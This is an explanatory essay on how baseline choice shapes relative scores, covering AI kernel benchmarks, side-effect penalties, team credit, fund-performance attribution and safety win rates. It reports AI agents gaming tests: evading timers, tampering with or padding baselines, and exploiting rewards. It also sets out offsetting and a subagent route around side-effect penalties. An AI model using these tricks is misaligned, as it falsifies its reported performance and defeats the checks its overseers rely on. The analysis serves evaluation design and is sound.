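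| Source | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Generated programs that evaded the timer | 82 of 250 (33%) |
| METR | o3's runs on a large set of software tasks that involved cheating | 0.7% |
| Shetty and Jain | Solutions that were hacks, averaged over models | 30% |
| Lin and colleagues | Agent submissions flagged for cheating | 14.5% |
| Thaman | Runs on speed tasks that involved any exploit | 0% to 15.8%, depending on the model |
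| *HPCAgent-Bench* | Submissions flagged for inspection, with protections on | 54 of 10,633 (0.5%) |

These rates aren't comparable, because the researchers used different models, tasks and definitions. METR's 0.7% is also for only one set of tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on a second set, RE-Bench, where o3 could read the whole scoring program. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run.

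None of these counts measures baseline tampering separately. Lin and colleagues list hidden work, stored answers, altered timers and reduced precision, but nothing that slows the baseline. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of hack. One is to call the baseline's own code instead of writing a kernel, which doesn't change the baseline's speed.

### When the baseline itself changes

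*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) collects 15 ways of cheating on KernelBench from public reports and describes only one as handicapping the baseline. In that case, the agent's program turns on a shared setting for faster, less precise arithmetic during its own run, then turns it off before the baseline runs.

The example comes from the published results of CUDA Agent, a system that Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained to write kernels. According to *Hardening Agent Benchmarks*, at least nine of ten sampled results from the easiest level fit this pattern. That would make baseline tampering routine in one prominent system, but the paper makes the claim in a single line, without explaining how the sample was chosen.

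Whether this is baseline tampering also depends on whether the fast mode was on at the start. If it was on, switching it off slowed the baseline. If it was off, the baseline ran at its usual speed, and the agent gained only from its own less precise arithmetic. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks* itself calls some submissions that use this mode "arguably legitimate".

The order of the runs matters too. *Kevin* (2025), an earlier project that trained a model on KernelBench, found that a kernel could pass the check by reusing output that the baseline had left in memory. The project fixed this by running the agent's kernel first. But if both programs share a process, the agent's kernel can then tamper with the baseline by leaving behind settings that affect it. Running the two programs in separate processes addresses both problems.

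CUDA Agent's reward also lets an agent gain from small changes to the baseline. Dai and colleagues found that raw speedup was a poor training signal because outliers and easy tasks dominated it, so they used a stepped reward instead. A correct program earns 1 point, or 2 if it is more than 5% faster than the ordinary version, or 3 if it also beats an automatically optimised version by that margin. An implausibly large speedup earns no more than a modest one. But if the agent's program and both baselines take 100 milliseconds, slowing the baselines to 106 raises the reward from 1 to 3. Dai and colleagues list five safeguards against cheating, but restoring shared settings between runs is not among them.

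Thaman gives the plainest example of tampering. An agent that has to make a program four times faster edits the test to run fewer repetitions and adds 50 milliseconds to the baseline's time. The reported speedup is 5.1 times, of which Thaman attributes 4.7 to the edits. If the speedup from the edits and the speedup from the program multiply, the program itself became only about 9% faster (5.1 / 4.7 ≈ 1.09).

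This example is weaker evidence than it looks, because Thaman's main text describes the appendix's excerpts as verbatim, but the appendix calls them synthetic reconstructions of recurring patterns. Tampering made up 19% of the exploits, including cases where agents edited checks or scoring scripts without touching a baseline. Evaluators found the tampering by logging every change to protected files. In Thaman's speed tasks, only times measured by a separate grader count, so padding a reported baseline should not raise an agent's score.

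Documented baseline tampering is rare, at least outside the disputed CUDA Agent results. One likely reason is that an agent can gain more by fooling the timer. To get a 5,309-fold speedup by slowing the baseline alone, an agent would have to make a 10-millisecond program run for 53 seconds, and someone would probably notice the delay.

Another reason is that some tests keep the baseline out of reach. NVIDIA's test scores a program by how much of the gap between the baseline and the hardware's limit it closes:

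score = (*B* − *L*) / ((*A* − *L*) + (*B* − *L*))

where *B* is the baseline's time, *A* the agent's and *L* the shortest time the chip should allow. With *L* = 50, *B* = 100 and *A* = 75, the score is 0.67. A baseline of 150 would raise it to 0.80, so including a physical limit doesn't make the baseline irrelevant. The protection comes from NVIDIA keeping the scoring baseline private and applying it after the run.

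The third, less reassuring possible reason is that current methods may miss small manipulations. METR found many of its cases by inspecting unusually high scores, and *Hardening Agent Benchmarks* counts an attack as successful only if it reports a speedup of at least 12 times. The paper's defences cut the success rate of known attacks from 62% to zero for one attacking model, but an agent that slowed its baseline by 30% would report a speedup far below 12 times and look like an ordinary success.

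### Performance gap recovered

AI agents now also do alignment research, where some results are relative scores with two baselines. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a strong model on a weak model's imperfect answers and measured

performance gap recovered = (result − weak baseline) / (ceiling − weak baseline)

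The weak baseline is the weak model's own score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. A value of 0% means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 100% means it reached the ceiling despite the poor supervision.

Suppose the weak model scores 60% and the strong model reaches 70% under its supervision. The measure then depends on the ceiling:

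| Ceiling | Calculation | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 / 20 | 50% |
| 75% | 10 / 15 | 67% |
| 70% | 10 / 10 | 100% |

The supervised model is the same in every row. A researcher could lower the ceiling by training the comparison model too briefly or with poor settings. This might happen by accident, since the ceiling is only meaningful if that model is trained well. Lowering the weak baseline also raises the measure. If the ceiling is 80% and the supervised model's score stays at 70%, reducing the weak model's reported score from 60% to 50% raises the measure from 50% to 67%.

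The measure is also unstable when the weak baseline is close to the ceiling. If the baseline is 78% and the ceiling is 80%, a one-point error in the result changes the gap recovered by 50 percentage points.

An agent that runs the whole experiment controls the weak baseline, the ceiling, and the result. If someone else measures the baseline and ceiling in advance, and the agent may only propose a training method, it can raise the baseline-relative score only by raising the result. It can still do that by cheating, for instance by training on the test's answers.

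*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) shows how close this is to current practice, though it uses different measures. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. The best methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had used. The paper also discusses a form of cheating in which a method secretly uses test data but still passes automated review.

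The agents' best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, but each researcher had at most eight hours to develop an idea and submitted it only once. Beating a day's work by an expert is impressive, but the result doesn't show that the agents can beat an expert who has time to run experiments and revise.

### Penalties for side effects

Researchers who design penalties for side effects have studied the choice of baseline more carefully than almost anyone else in AI safety. For example, a robot told to fetch something may break a vase on the way, and nobody can list in advance everything it should leave alone. Penalizing the robot for any change it makes to its environment might help, but the designer has to choose a baseline to measure that change against.

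*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna et al., 2018) compares three baselines. The first is the world as it was at the start. The second is the world as it would now be if the agent had never done anything. The third, called stepwise inaction, is reset at every step to the world as it would be if the agent did nothing from that moment.

Two conveyor belts show the difference. On one, a vase is moving towards the edge, where it will fall and break, and the robot earns 10 points for lifting it off. On the other, a dish of sushi is moving towards a customer who will eat it, and the robot has no task involving it. Suppose the robot loses one point per minute for each object whose condition (broken or whole, eaten or uneaten) differs from the baseline.

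| Baseline | What the robot does with the vase | What the robot does with the sushi |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | Saves it | Takes it off the belt so that nobody eats it |
| The world if the robot had never acted | Saves it, then puts it back to break | Leaves it alone |
| Stepwise inaction | Saves it | Leaves it alone |

If the baseline is the starting state, an eaten dish counts as a change, even though the customer caused it. The robot can avoid the penalty by stopping the customer from eating, which researchers call interference.

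The second baseline solves that problem, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But if the robot had never acted, the vase would have broken, so a robot that saves the vase loses a point for every minute it stays whole, or 60 points in an hour. The robot scores higher if it collects its 10 points and then puts the vase back on the belt. This is called offsetting, and here it undoes what the designer wanted.

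Stepwise inaction avoids both. The robot pays once for saving the vase, because doing nothing at that moment would have let it break. From then on, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so putting it back would incur a new penalty. (The comparison has to look far enough ahead to include the fall.)

Krakovna and colleagues also replaced the crude count of changed objects with a measure called relative reachability. For each possible state, it compares how easily the agent could reach that state from the baseline and from its current state, and penalises any loss. If ten equally important states are within easy reach in the baseline, and the agent's action puts three permanently out of reach, the penalty is 0.3. Breaking a vase incurs a larger penalty than moving it because nobody can undo the break. Calculating reachability for every pair of states is feasible in a small simulated world but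 not in a large one.

Krakovna and colleagues note that a stepwise inaction baseline does not penalize an agent for damage that would also have happened if it had done nothing. For a robot driving a car, doing nothing usually means a crash, so the penalty gives it no reason to avoid the damage a crash would cause. An agent can therefore gain from sabotage by getting into situations where inaction would be disastrous, unless it is penalized for entering them. A better baseline for the car would be to keep following the road, but designers would need to find such a default for every task.

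In 2019, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed a related penalty, attainable utility preservation. It gives the agent a set of extra goals that it isn't trying to achieve, and measures how much each action changes its ability to achieve them:

penalty = Σ |ability to achieve goal *i* after the action − ability after doing nothing|

Suppose doing nothing leaves the agent with abilities of 10, 8 and 6 on three extra goals, and an action would change them to 10, 3 and 9. The penalty is the total change, 0 + 5 + 3 = 8. Because the penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, it discourages the agent from gathering power it doesn't need. The goals can be random, so designers don't have to know in advance what matters.

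This penalty also uses a stepwise baseline, and Stuart Armstrong showed in 2020 how an agent might exploit that. The agent builds a second machine that pursues the agent's real goal and keeps the agent's abilities the same whether the agent acts or not. The two terms in the formula are then equal, so the penalty is zero however much the second machine changes the world. The agent is penalized for building the machine but not for what the machine does later, because those actions are part of the baseline.

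Another criticism is that some offsetting is good. A robot that opens the front door to go shopping should close it on the way out, or the wind may knock over a vase. A stepwise baseline penalizes the robot for opening the door. Once the door is open, doing nothing means leaving it open, so closing it counts as a further change. A designer who wants the robot to close the door but not to put the first vase back on the belt has to tell it which effects were the purpose of the task, because the baseline can't provide that information.

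Most of the experiments behind these proposals used small grid worlds, where the designers could check every possible action. The results are so good evidence that each baseline creates the incentives described, but weak evidence about how often a capable agent in a complicated setting would act on those incentives.

### Credit in a team

Side-effect penalties make an agent want a small gap between the world with its action and the world without it. When several agents work together, designers sometimes reward a large gap instead. If every agent receives the team's total score, one that does nothing earns as much as the others. A difference reward addresses this by paying each agent

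team's result − team's result without that agent's action

*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) calculates an agent's credit directly, by replaying one step of a simulated fire with and without that agent's effort to suppress it. The credit is the burning the agent prevented, divided by the size of the map. Both replays use the same random events, so the difference can't be due to luck, such as a favorable wind.

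Outside a simulator, the second term is much harder to obtain. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) notes that estimating it takes too much computation for language models that write long answers, because each estimate requires generating another answer. A method called COMA uses less computation by learning from experience to predict what the team would have achieved, but the baseline is only as accurate as the prediction.

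The rest of the team may also behave unusually when one agent is removed. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), several AI agents each describe a region of a medical image, and another combines their notes into a report. Removing one agent's notes shows what it contributed, but the result also depends on how well the combining agent handles missing notes, which it never encountered in training. If it handles them badly, the removed agent can get a lot of credit for that reason alone.

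An agent can also raise its score by making its colleagues depend on it. Suppose a firefighting team saves 90 acres with the agent and 70 without it, so the agent's credit is 20. If the agent keeps a map to itself, the team might save 85 acres with it and only 40 without it. The agent's credit then rises to 45, even though the team saves five fewer acres.

An agent can't gain this way if it has no influence on the baseline, because it can then raise its credit only by raising the team's result. When the baseline comes from replaying a single step, the agent's current action can't affect it, since both versions start from the same moment, but earlier actions can, because they helped create that moment. The learning method in the wildfire study adds up credit from later steps, so an agent gets credit for travelling to a fire that it later suppresses. In principle, the same sum could reward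 an agent for letting a fire grow first, because a larger fire leaves more burning to prevent.

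## How does finance separate a manager's skill from the market's movement?

Analysts can't replay a year in the stock market with one manager removed, as researchers can with a simulated fire, so they estimate what a fund would have earned without any skill and credit the manager with the rest. In an interview with Cao (2020), *Roger G. Ibbotson What Works in Asset Allocation*, the economist Roger Ibbotson recalled that before this became the custom, people considered an investor a genius if the market was up.

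Analysts now use two kinds of method. Regression uses a fund's past returns to estimate how closely it follows the market. Arithmetic attribution starts from the fund's holdings.

### Alpha and beta

Roll's imaginary contest used a formula for alpha, the return left over after an adjustment for the market. Jensen (1968), in *The Performance of Mutual Funds in the Period 1945-1964*, showed how to estimate it from a fund's history by fitting a straight line:

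fund's return − risk-free rate = alpha + beta × (index's return − risk-free rate) + error

Each year gives one point on a graph of the fund's return above the risk-free rate against the index's return above that rate. The slope of the line fitted to these points is beta. The intercept is alpha, the fund's expected return above the risk-free rate in a year when the index only matches that rate.

Adjusting for beta removes the credit or blame for how much market risk a fund takes. The funds in Jensen's sample had an average beta of 0.84. If the index beats safe debt by 10 points, a fund with that beta should beat safe debt by 8.4. Subtracting the index's return from the fund's would then put the fund 1.6 points behind because of its beta, not its manager's skill. If the index trails safe debt by 10 points, the fund comes out 1.6 points ahead for the same reason.

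Jensen studied 10 to 20 years of returns for each of 115 funds. After expenses, the average alpha was −1.1% a year, and 76 funds had negative alphas. Adding back management expenses raised the average to −0.4%, so the funds apparently didn't pick shares well enough to cover even their brokers' commissions.

Individual alphas were much less certain than the average. One fund had an estimated alpha of +2.2% a year over 20 years, but the standard error was about 2.5 points, too large to tell that manager apart from one with no skill.

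Jensen complained that earlier studies only ranked funds against each other. He offered alpha as an absolute measure, on which someone who buys shares at random and holds them should score zero. This improves on a ranking, but the zero point still depends on the index, as Roll objected.

Alpha also mixes two skills, choosing shares and guessing where the market will go. Suppose the index beats safe debt by 20 points in half of all years and trails it by 10 in the others. A manager who can't pick shares guesses correctly every time, and holds a beta of 1.5 in good years and 0.5 in bad ones. The fund then beats safe debt by 30 points or trails it by 5. A line through those results has a slope of 1.17 and an intercept of 6.7, so the manager gets an alpha of 6.7 points for timing alone. The true gain over a constant beta of 1 is 7.5 points. (Jensen's paper states that alpha will overstate timing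 skill, but in this example it slightly understates it.)

### Adding more baselines

Comparing a fund with a single index can't show whether its manager picked good small companies or merely owned small companies in a year when they all did well. Sharpe (1992), in *Asset Allocation*, instead compared each fund with its own mixture of 12 indexes, covering different kinds of shares and bonds. The mixture's return is the fund's "style", and the difference between the fund's return and the mixture's is the fund's "selection".

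A computer finds the mixture whose monthly returns most closely track the fund's, apart from a constant gap. It doesn't look for the mixture that earned the most, so the method isn't designed to make the fund look bad. Sharpe also required each weight to be between 0 and 100% and the weights to total 100%. Without those limits, the best fit for one Vanguard fund included −70% in medium-term government bonds, although the fund's policy was to invest in shares. With them, the fit was slightly worse, but the mixture was far more sensible, with about 70% in cheap large companies and 30% in small ones.

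Sharpe then estimated each month's mixture from the previous 60 months, so that nobody could choose it after seeing the result. The table gives the average monthly lead for the Vanguard fund and for Fidelity Magellan, a very popular fund at the time, from 1986 to 1989:

| Fund | Lead over the S&P 500 | Lead over its own style |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity Magellan | +0.18 points | +0.57 points |
| Vanguard Trustees' Commingled U.S. | −0.20 points | −0.06 points |

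Compared with the S&P 500, Magellan looked ordinary and the Vanguard fund looked poor, because both owned kinds of shares that did badly in those years. Only Magellan's lead over its own style was clearly distinguishable from chance, partly because the lead was larger and partly because the better baseline removed noise, reducing the standard deviation of the monthly difference from 1.48 points to 1.05.

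According to Sharpe, a fund's style is the investor's responsibility, since anyone buying the Vanguard fund could have known that it favoured small, cheap companies. This argument holds only if the investor could have bought the same style without the manager. Sharpe therefore wanted a baseline to be a realistic alternative, hard to beat, low in cost, and identifiable in advance.

Multi-factor models extend Jensen's regression by adding more portfolios, each with its own beta. Suppose a fund has an alpha of 3 points against the whole market in a year when small companies' returns beat large companies' by 4 points. If the fund has a beta of 0.6 on that difference and its market beta stays the same, the model attributes 2.4 points (0.6 × 4) to small companies, and alpha falls to 0.6 points.

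When the returns of small companies are added as a baseline, gains from holding those companies no longer count as skill. This is fair for a manager who always buys small companies, but not for one who bought them after correctly predicting that they would do well. Each added baseline excludes some return from the measure of skill, and the regression can't show whether skill produced that return.

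Berk and van Binsbergen (2013), in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, object to alpha for a different reason. Alpha is a percentage, so a manager who beats the market by 5% with $10 million scores higher than one who beats it by 1% with $1 billion, although the first makes $500,000 and the second $10 million. They instead measured the money a fund extracts from the market, and found that the average fund gains about $2 million a year and that differences in skill last for as long as ten years. This result is much more favorable to managers than Jensen's, and much of the difference comes from the choice of measure.

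### Allocation, selection and interaction

Arithmetic attribution needs no regression. Brinson, Hood and Beebower (1986), in *Determinants of Portfolio Performance*, set out the standard method, which splits a manager's lead according to the decisions that produced it. Suppose an index has two sectors, technology and utilities:

| | Index's weight | Manager's weight | Index's return | Manager's return |
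|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 50% | 70% | 10% | 9% |
| Utilities | 50% | 30% | 2% | 3% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 6.0% | 7.2% |

The manager is 1.2 points ahead. To explain the lead, the analyst calculates the returns of two imaginary portfolios. One has the manager's weights and the index's returns, and earns 7.6% (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2). The other has the index's weights and the manager's returns, and earns 6.0% (0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 3). The lead then splits into three terms:

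- allocation = 7.6 − 6.0 = +1.6
- selection = 6.0 − 6.0 = 0
- interaction = 7.2 − 7.6 − 6.0 + 6.0 = −0.4

Allocation is the gain from putting more money into the sector with the higher return. The manager moved 20% of the fund from utilities, which returned 2%, to technology, which returned 10%. The move gained 20% of the 8-point difference, or 1.6 points.

Selection is the gain from picking shares within each sector, calculated as if the manager had kept the index's weights. The manager's technology shares trailed their sector by 1 point, and the utility shares beat theirs by 1 point. The index has half its money in each sector, so the two differences cancel.

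But the manager didn't have half the money in each. The manager put an extra 20% of the fund into the weak technology picks, which lowered the return by 0.2 points, and 20% less into the good utility picks, which lowered it by another 0.2. The interaction term is the sum of these two effects, or −0.4 points. For a single sector, it equals the difference in weight between the fund and the benchmark multiplied by the difference in return. As Leerink notes in *Multi Period Performance Attribution*, it is therefore also positive when a manager picks badly in a sector but holds less of it than the benchmark does.

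The original formula can mislead when an analyst applies it sector by sector. It gives utilities an allocation effect of −0.4 points (−20% × 2%), as if holding less of the worse sector had been a mistake. A version that Brinson published with Nimrod Fachler in 1985 compares each sector with the whole index. Utilities trailed the index by 4 points, so holding 20 points less of them earned +0.8. Technology beat it by 4 points, so holding 20 points more also earned +0.8. The total is still 1.6.

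The three terms always add up to the manager's lead, which can make an attribution look more certain than it is. The attribution shows where the 1.2 points came from but not whether the manager would earn them again. Plantinga, in *Performance Attribution and the Accuracy of Detecting Timing and Selection Skills*, tested the method on simulated managers who had only timing skill or only selection skill. The results suggest that its measurements of timing skill are very uncertain.

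### Who gets the interaction term?

Brinson and colleagues labelled the interaction term "other". They expected active decisions about timing and selection to add value, but had no expectation about the sign of this term. According to Acadifi's *How does the Brinson performance attribution model decompose portfolio returns*, some versions report it separately and others fold it into selection. It could equally go into allocation:

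| Treatment | Allocation | Selection | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported separately | +1.6 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Added to selection | +1.6 | −0.4 | – |
| Added to allocation | +1.2 | 0 | – |

If one person sets the weights and another picks the shares, their bonuses may depend on whether the interaction term is added to selection or to allocation. The argument for adding it to selection is that the stock picker lost 1 point on 70% of the fund, not on the benchmark's 50%. The stock picker can reply that somebody else chose the 70%, and that this person should perhaps have noticed that the firm was weak in technology.

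Neither choice is obviously right. If the weights were set first and the picker knew how much money would be at stake, assigning the interaction to selection seems fair. If the person setting the weights expected the picker to be strong in technology, the interaction belongs to the weighting decision. When nobody knows who decided what, reporting the term separately is the most honest option, even though it leaves 0.4 points unassigned.

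### Why the effects don't add up over time

Suppose the index returns 0% in each of two years. Good allocation puts the manager 10 points ahead in the first year, and bad selection puts the manager 10 points behind in the second. The effects sum to zero, but the fund has gone from $100 to $110 to $99, so it is 1% behind the index.

The missing dollar comes from both decisions together. The second year's 10% loss was $11 instead of $10 because the first year's gain had made the fund bigger. This is the interaction problem again, but between years instead of between decisions. An analyst can attribute the dollar to selection, since the fund lost it in the second year, or use a formula to spread it over both years.

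Sharpe avoided this problem by adding up the monthly differences, and pointed out that compounding them wouldn't give the true gap between the fund and its baseline either. Ratios do compound correctly. In the two-sector example, the fund ends the year with 1.072 / 1.06 = 1.0113 times as much money as the index, and after two such years it has 1.0113² = 1.0228 times as much. But using ratios doesn't settle how to split each year's result between allocation and selection, so the dispute over interaction remains.

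### What "policy explains over 90%" means

Brinson and colleagues applied their method to 91 large American pension plans from 1974 to 1983. They compared each plan's quarterly returns with those of its "policy", a passive portfolio of market indexes held in the plan's normal proportions of shares, bonds and cash. On average, policy explained 93.6% of the variation in a plan's returns.

The figure is an R², the share of a plan's ups and downs over time that match those of its policy portfolio. It doesn't show that the mix of shares and bonds determines nearly everything, or that the choice of manager hardly matters. A plan that trailed its policy by exactly 1 point every quarter would have an R² of 100% despite its manager's poor performance.

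The figure is a poor guide to differences between plans, as the study's own results show. Policy returns were nearly the same for every plan, from 9.5% to 10.6% a year, while actual returns ranged from 5.9% to 13.4%. Most of the difference in returns between plans must therefore have come from something other than policy. On average, active management lowered the plans' returns by 1.1 percentage points a year.

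In *Does Asset Allocation Policy Explain 40, 90, or 100 Percent of Performance?*, Ibbotson and Kaplan (2000) separated three questions that people had been confusing. They used ten years of returns for 94 mutual funds that held both shares and bonds, and five years of returns for 58 pension funds.

| Question | Mutual funds | Pension funds |
|---|---|---|
| How much of a typical fund's ups and downs does its policy explain? | 88% | 91% |
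| How much of the difference between funds does policy explain? | 40% | 35% |
| How large is the policy's return compared with the fund's, on average? | 104% | 99% |

The 40% figure depends on how actively managers trade. Ibbotson and Kaplan calculated that it would have been 81% if the mutual funds had strayed half as far from their policies, and 14% if they had strayed one and a half times as far.

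Even the 90% figure reflects policy less than it seems to, because most of the explanatory power came from being in the market at all. When Ibbotson and Kaplan compared every mutual fund with the S&P 500, the average R² was still 75%, against 81% when they used each fund's own policy. Xiong, Ibbotson and colleagues (2010) make the same point about the 1986 result.

This is a problem of baseline choice. Ibbotson and Kaplan credit an earlier study with noticing that the 1986 method implicitly compares each policy with keeping all the money in cash. If the baseline is instead the average fund's policy, which explains 79% of the variation, a fund's own policy explains only about 12% of the rest ((81.4 − 78.8) / (100 − 78.8)).

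### Measures that managers can't game

Alpha and attribution both assume that the manager is trying to earn money, not to score well. A manager who knows the formula may do the latter. The Sharpe ratio, another of Sharpe's inventions, is an easy target:

Sharpe ratio = average return above the risk-free rate / standard deviation of that return

The standard deviation used in the Sharpe ratio counts unusually good results as risk. In *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) imagined an analyst who always knows which half of the companies in each industry will do better. The analyst never has a losing year, yet the Sharpe ratio is only 4.26 because some years are much better than others. A manager can therefore raise the ratio by giving up the best results. The most effective method is to sell options, which work like insurance against extreme market movements.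 The fund collects small, regular premiums and occasionally takes a very large loss.

Suppose such a fund beats safe debt by 1% in 98 months out of 100 and loses 49% in the other two. Its average gain is zero, but it has a 48% chance (0.98³⁶) of going three years without such a loss. Its Sharpe ratio would then be infinite, because its returns would show no variation. Goetzmann and colleagues describe a Dallas hedge fund that boasted of the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry in 1998, apparently in part because it sold insurance against a fall in share prices. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in it.

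Goetzmann, Ingersoll, Spiegel and Welch went on to conclude in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007) that a measure can resist this under certain conditions. Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, lists four requirements. The measure must give each fund a single score, and the score must not depend on how much money the fund has. A manager without information must not be able to raise the expected score by departing from the benchmark index, but a manager with real information should be able to. The measure must also be consistent with standard theories of how markets reach equilibrium.

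These requirements lead to a formula that averages a power of the fund's returns:

score = 1 / ((1 − *ρ*) × Δ*t*) × ln(average of [(1 + fund's return) / (1 + risk-free rate)]^(1 − *ρ*))

Here Δ*t* is the length of each period in years, and *ρ* measures how much investors dislike risk. A score of 3% means the fund was worth as much to the investor as a riskless asset paying 3 percentage points a year more than safe debt. Losses lower the score by more than equal gains raise it, so a manager can't expect to raise the score by taking extra risk for no reward. Each period also counts separately, so a manager with a lucky start can't lock in a good score by moving everything into safe debt.

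With *ρ* = 3, the insurance-selling fund would score about −22% a year in the long run. If its three years passed without a disaster, it would score +12%. The measure prevents managers from raising their score on average, but it can't reflect a loss that hasn't happened yet.

The measure can't detect false data either. A manager can raise the score by smoothing, which means spreading reported losses over several periods, although Rácz writes that this isn't possible. A fund that gains 30% and then loses 20% relative to safe debt scores −3.7% a year at *ρ* = 3. If it reports the same total as two gains of 2%, it scores +2%.

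A related calculation can raise suspicion in both cases. If a fund's score hardly changes when *ρ* rises from 2 to 3, its reported returns contain almost no risk. Rácz describes a study in which Brown and colleagues used this idea to single out 34 of 1,710 hedge funds. Other statistical tests also flagged about 80% of those 34.

The main cost of the measure is that somebody has to choose *ρ*. Rácz reports empirical values from 0.2 to 10, and the 2007 paper used 2 to 4. Even within the narrower range, the choice can reverse a ranking:

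| Fund's returns relative to safe debt | Score, *ρ* = 2 | Score, *ρ* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| +30%, then −10% | 6.2% | 3.0% |
| +5%, then +5% | 4.9% | 4.9% |

*ρ* can be set so that the benchmark index is the best investment for someone with no special information. That makes the choice of *ρ* less arbitrary, but it brings back the question of which index to use.

A sound performance measure doesn't guarantee that bonuses will reward skill, either. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* proves that unskilled managers can game any pay scheme meant to reward superior performance and capture a sizable share of the fees intended for skilled ones, even if the employer delays payment, takes back bonuses after later losses or penalizes poor results. If 100 managers independently sold insurance as in the example, about 48 would finish three years with a perfect record, and an employer looking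 only at returns couldn't tell them from managers who had earned the same 1% a month through skill.

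## Which calculations isolate an AI system's own improvement?

When a relative score is a ratio or a win rate, the same improvement in an AI system can change the score more against one baseline than against another. The effect of the system's own improvement and the effect of the baseline change then don't add up to the whole change in score. Analysts face the same problem when they split a fund manager's lead over a benchmark into allocation and selection, because part of the lead belongs to both.

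Economists and psychometricians have established tools for isolating this kind of improvement. AI researchers have borrowed several of them to study capabilities, for example to separate a model's contribution from that of the software around it. No published study appears to have used them to split a change in a relative safety score into an own effect and a baseline effect. Using them this way is therefore an adaptation from other fields, and nobody has tested how well it works.

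### Four scores instead of two

Suppose a judge compares a developer's chatbot with a rival's on the same dangerous requests and picks the safer answer each time. Last year the developer's chatbot won 50% of the comparisons. Both companies have since released new versions, and the developer's new chatbot beats the rival's new one 70% of the time. An evaluator who still has both old models can run the two missing pairings, with the same requests and the same judge for all four:

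| | Old baseline | New baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 50% | 62% |
| New system | 54% | 70% |

Against the old baseline, the new system scores 4 points higher than the old one (54 − 50). This is the own effect. The old system scores 12 points higher against the new baseline than against the old one (62 − 50) because the rival got worse. This is the baseline effect. Together, these effects account for 16 of the 20 points gained. The other 4 are the interaction (70 − 54 − 62 + 50), which arises because the developer's improvement adds 4 points against the old baseline and 8 against the new one.

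One way to split the interaction is to average over the two possible orders of the changes. If the system changes first, it gets 4 points and the baseline gets 16. If the baseline changes first, the system gets 8 points and the baseline gets 12. The averages are 6 for the system and 14 for the baseline, so each gets half of the interaction.

The Shapley method comes from a game theorist's solution to dividing a group's winnings among its members. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, explain that it is the only rule with all four of these properties: the contributions add up to the total, the order of the factors doesn't matter, a factor that never changes the result gets nothing, and the split is linear in the outcome, so doubling the outcome doubles every contribution.

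Those properties make the split consistent, but dividing the interaction equally is still a convention. The 8 is the right figure for someone who wants to know how much the upgrade helps against today's rival, and the 4 is right for someone who wants a fixed standard of comparison. If a developer publishes all four scores, readers can calculate whichever figure they need.

The own effect may also be too small to measure. If each of the four scores came from 500 separate requests, the standard error would be about 3.2 points for the 4-point own effect and about 4.3 for the interaction, so neither would be distinguishable from zero. The averaged own effect of 6 points would be more reliable, with a standard error of about 2.2, because it uses all four scores. Using the same requests for every pairing usually reduces these errors.

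### Ratios and win rates

Logarithms remove the interaction from ratios. In the earlier example of two chatbots, the developer's harmful-answer rate rose from 10% to 11% and the rival's from 12% to 18%. The rival's rate divided by the developer's therefore rose from 1.20 to 1.64, or by a factor of 1.36. The rival's change contributed a factor of 1.50 (18 / 12) and the developer's a factor of 0.91 (10 / 11), and in logarithms these add up:

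ln 1.36 = ln 1.50 + ln 0.91, or 0.31 = 0.41 − 0.10

This fails if either rate is zero, because zero has no logarithm.

For win rates, the equivalent is the log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the chance of winning. Log-odds add exactly under the chess rating formula, so the gains to 54% and 62% would combine to a win rate of about 66% for the new system against the new baseline. The actual figure in the example is 70%, so some interaction remains. It could be noise, or the new chatbot might have improved on the same requests where the rival got worse.

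The scale matters little in this example, because the averaged own effect is 30% of the rise in percentage points and 31% in log-odds. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), which used the Shapley method to explain improvements in image recognition, also found that switching to log-odds changed its results little. The difference could be larger for win rates near 0% or 100%, where a small change in percentage points is a large change in log-odds.

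### When the judge changes too

A new judge or test version is a third factor, and it doubles the number of scores from four to eight. Suppose the developer published last year's result using an older judge, which gave its chatbot a win rate of 46%:

| | Old system, old baseline | New system, old baseline | Old system, new baseline | New system, new baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 46% | 48% | 56% | 62% |
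| New judge | 50% | 54% | 62% | 70% |

The published score has risen 24 points, from 46% to 70%. The changes to the system, the baseline and the judge can happen in six orders. The system's change adds 2 points (48 − 46) in the two orders where it comes first and 8 points (70 − 62) in the two where it comes last. When it comes second, it adds 6 points (62 − 56) if the baseline has already changed, or 4 (54 − 50) if the judge has. The average over all six orders is 5 points. The same calculation attributes 13 points to the baseline change and 6 to the judge change.

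An evaluator who no longer has the old judge can run the four pairings with the new one, which again attributes 6 points to the system and 14 to the baseline. The remaining 4 points (50 − 46) are then the effect of the new judge on the two old models. The system's own effect is 1 point higher than before because the old judge detected less of the improvement.

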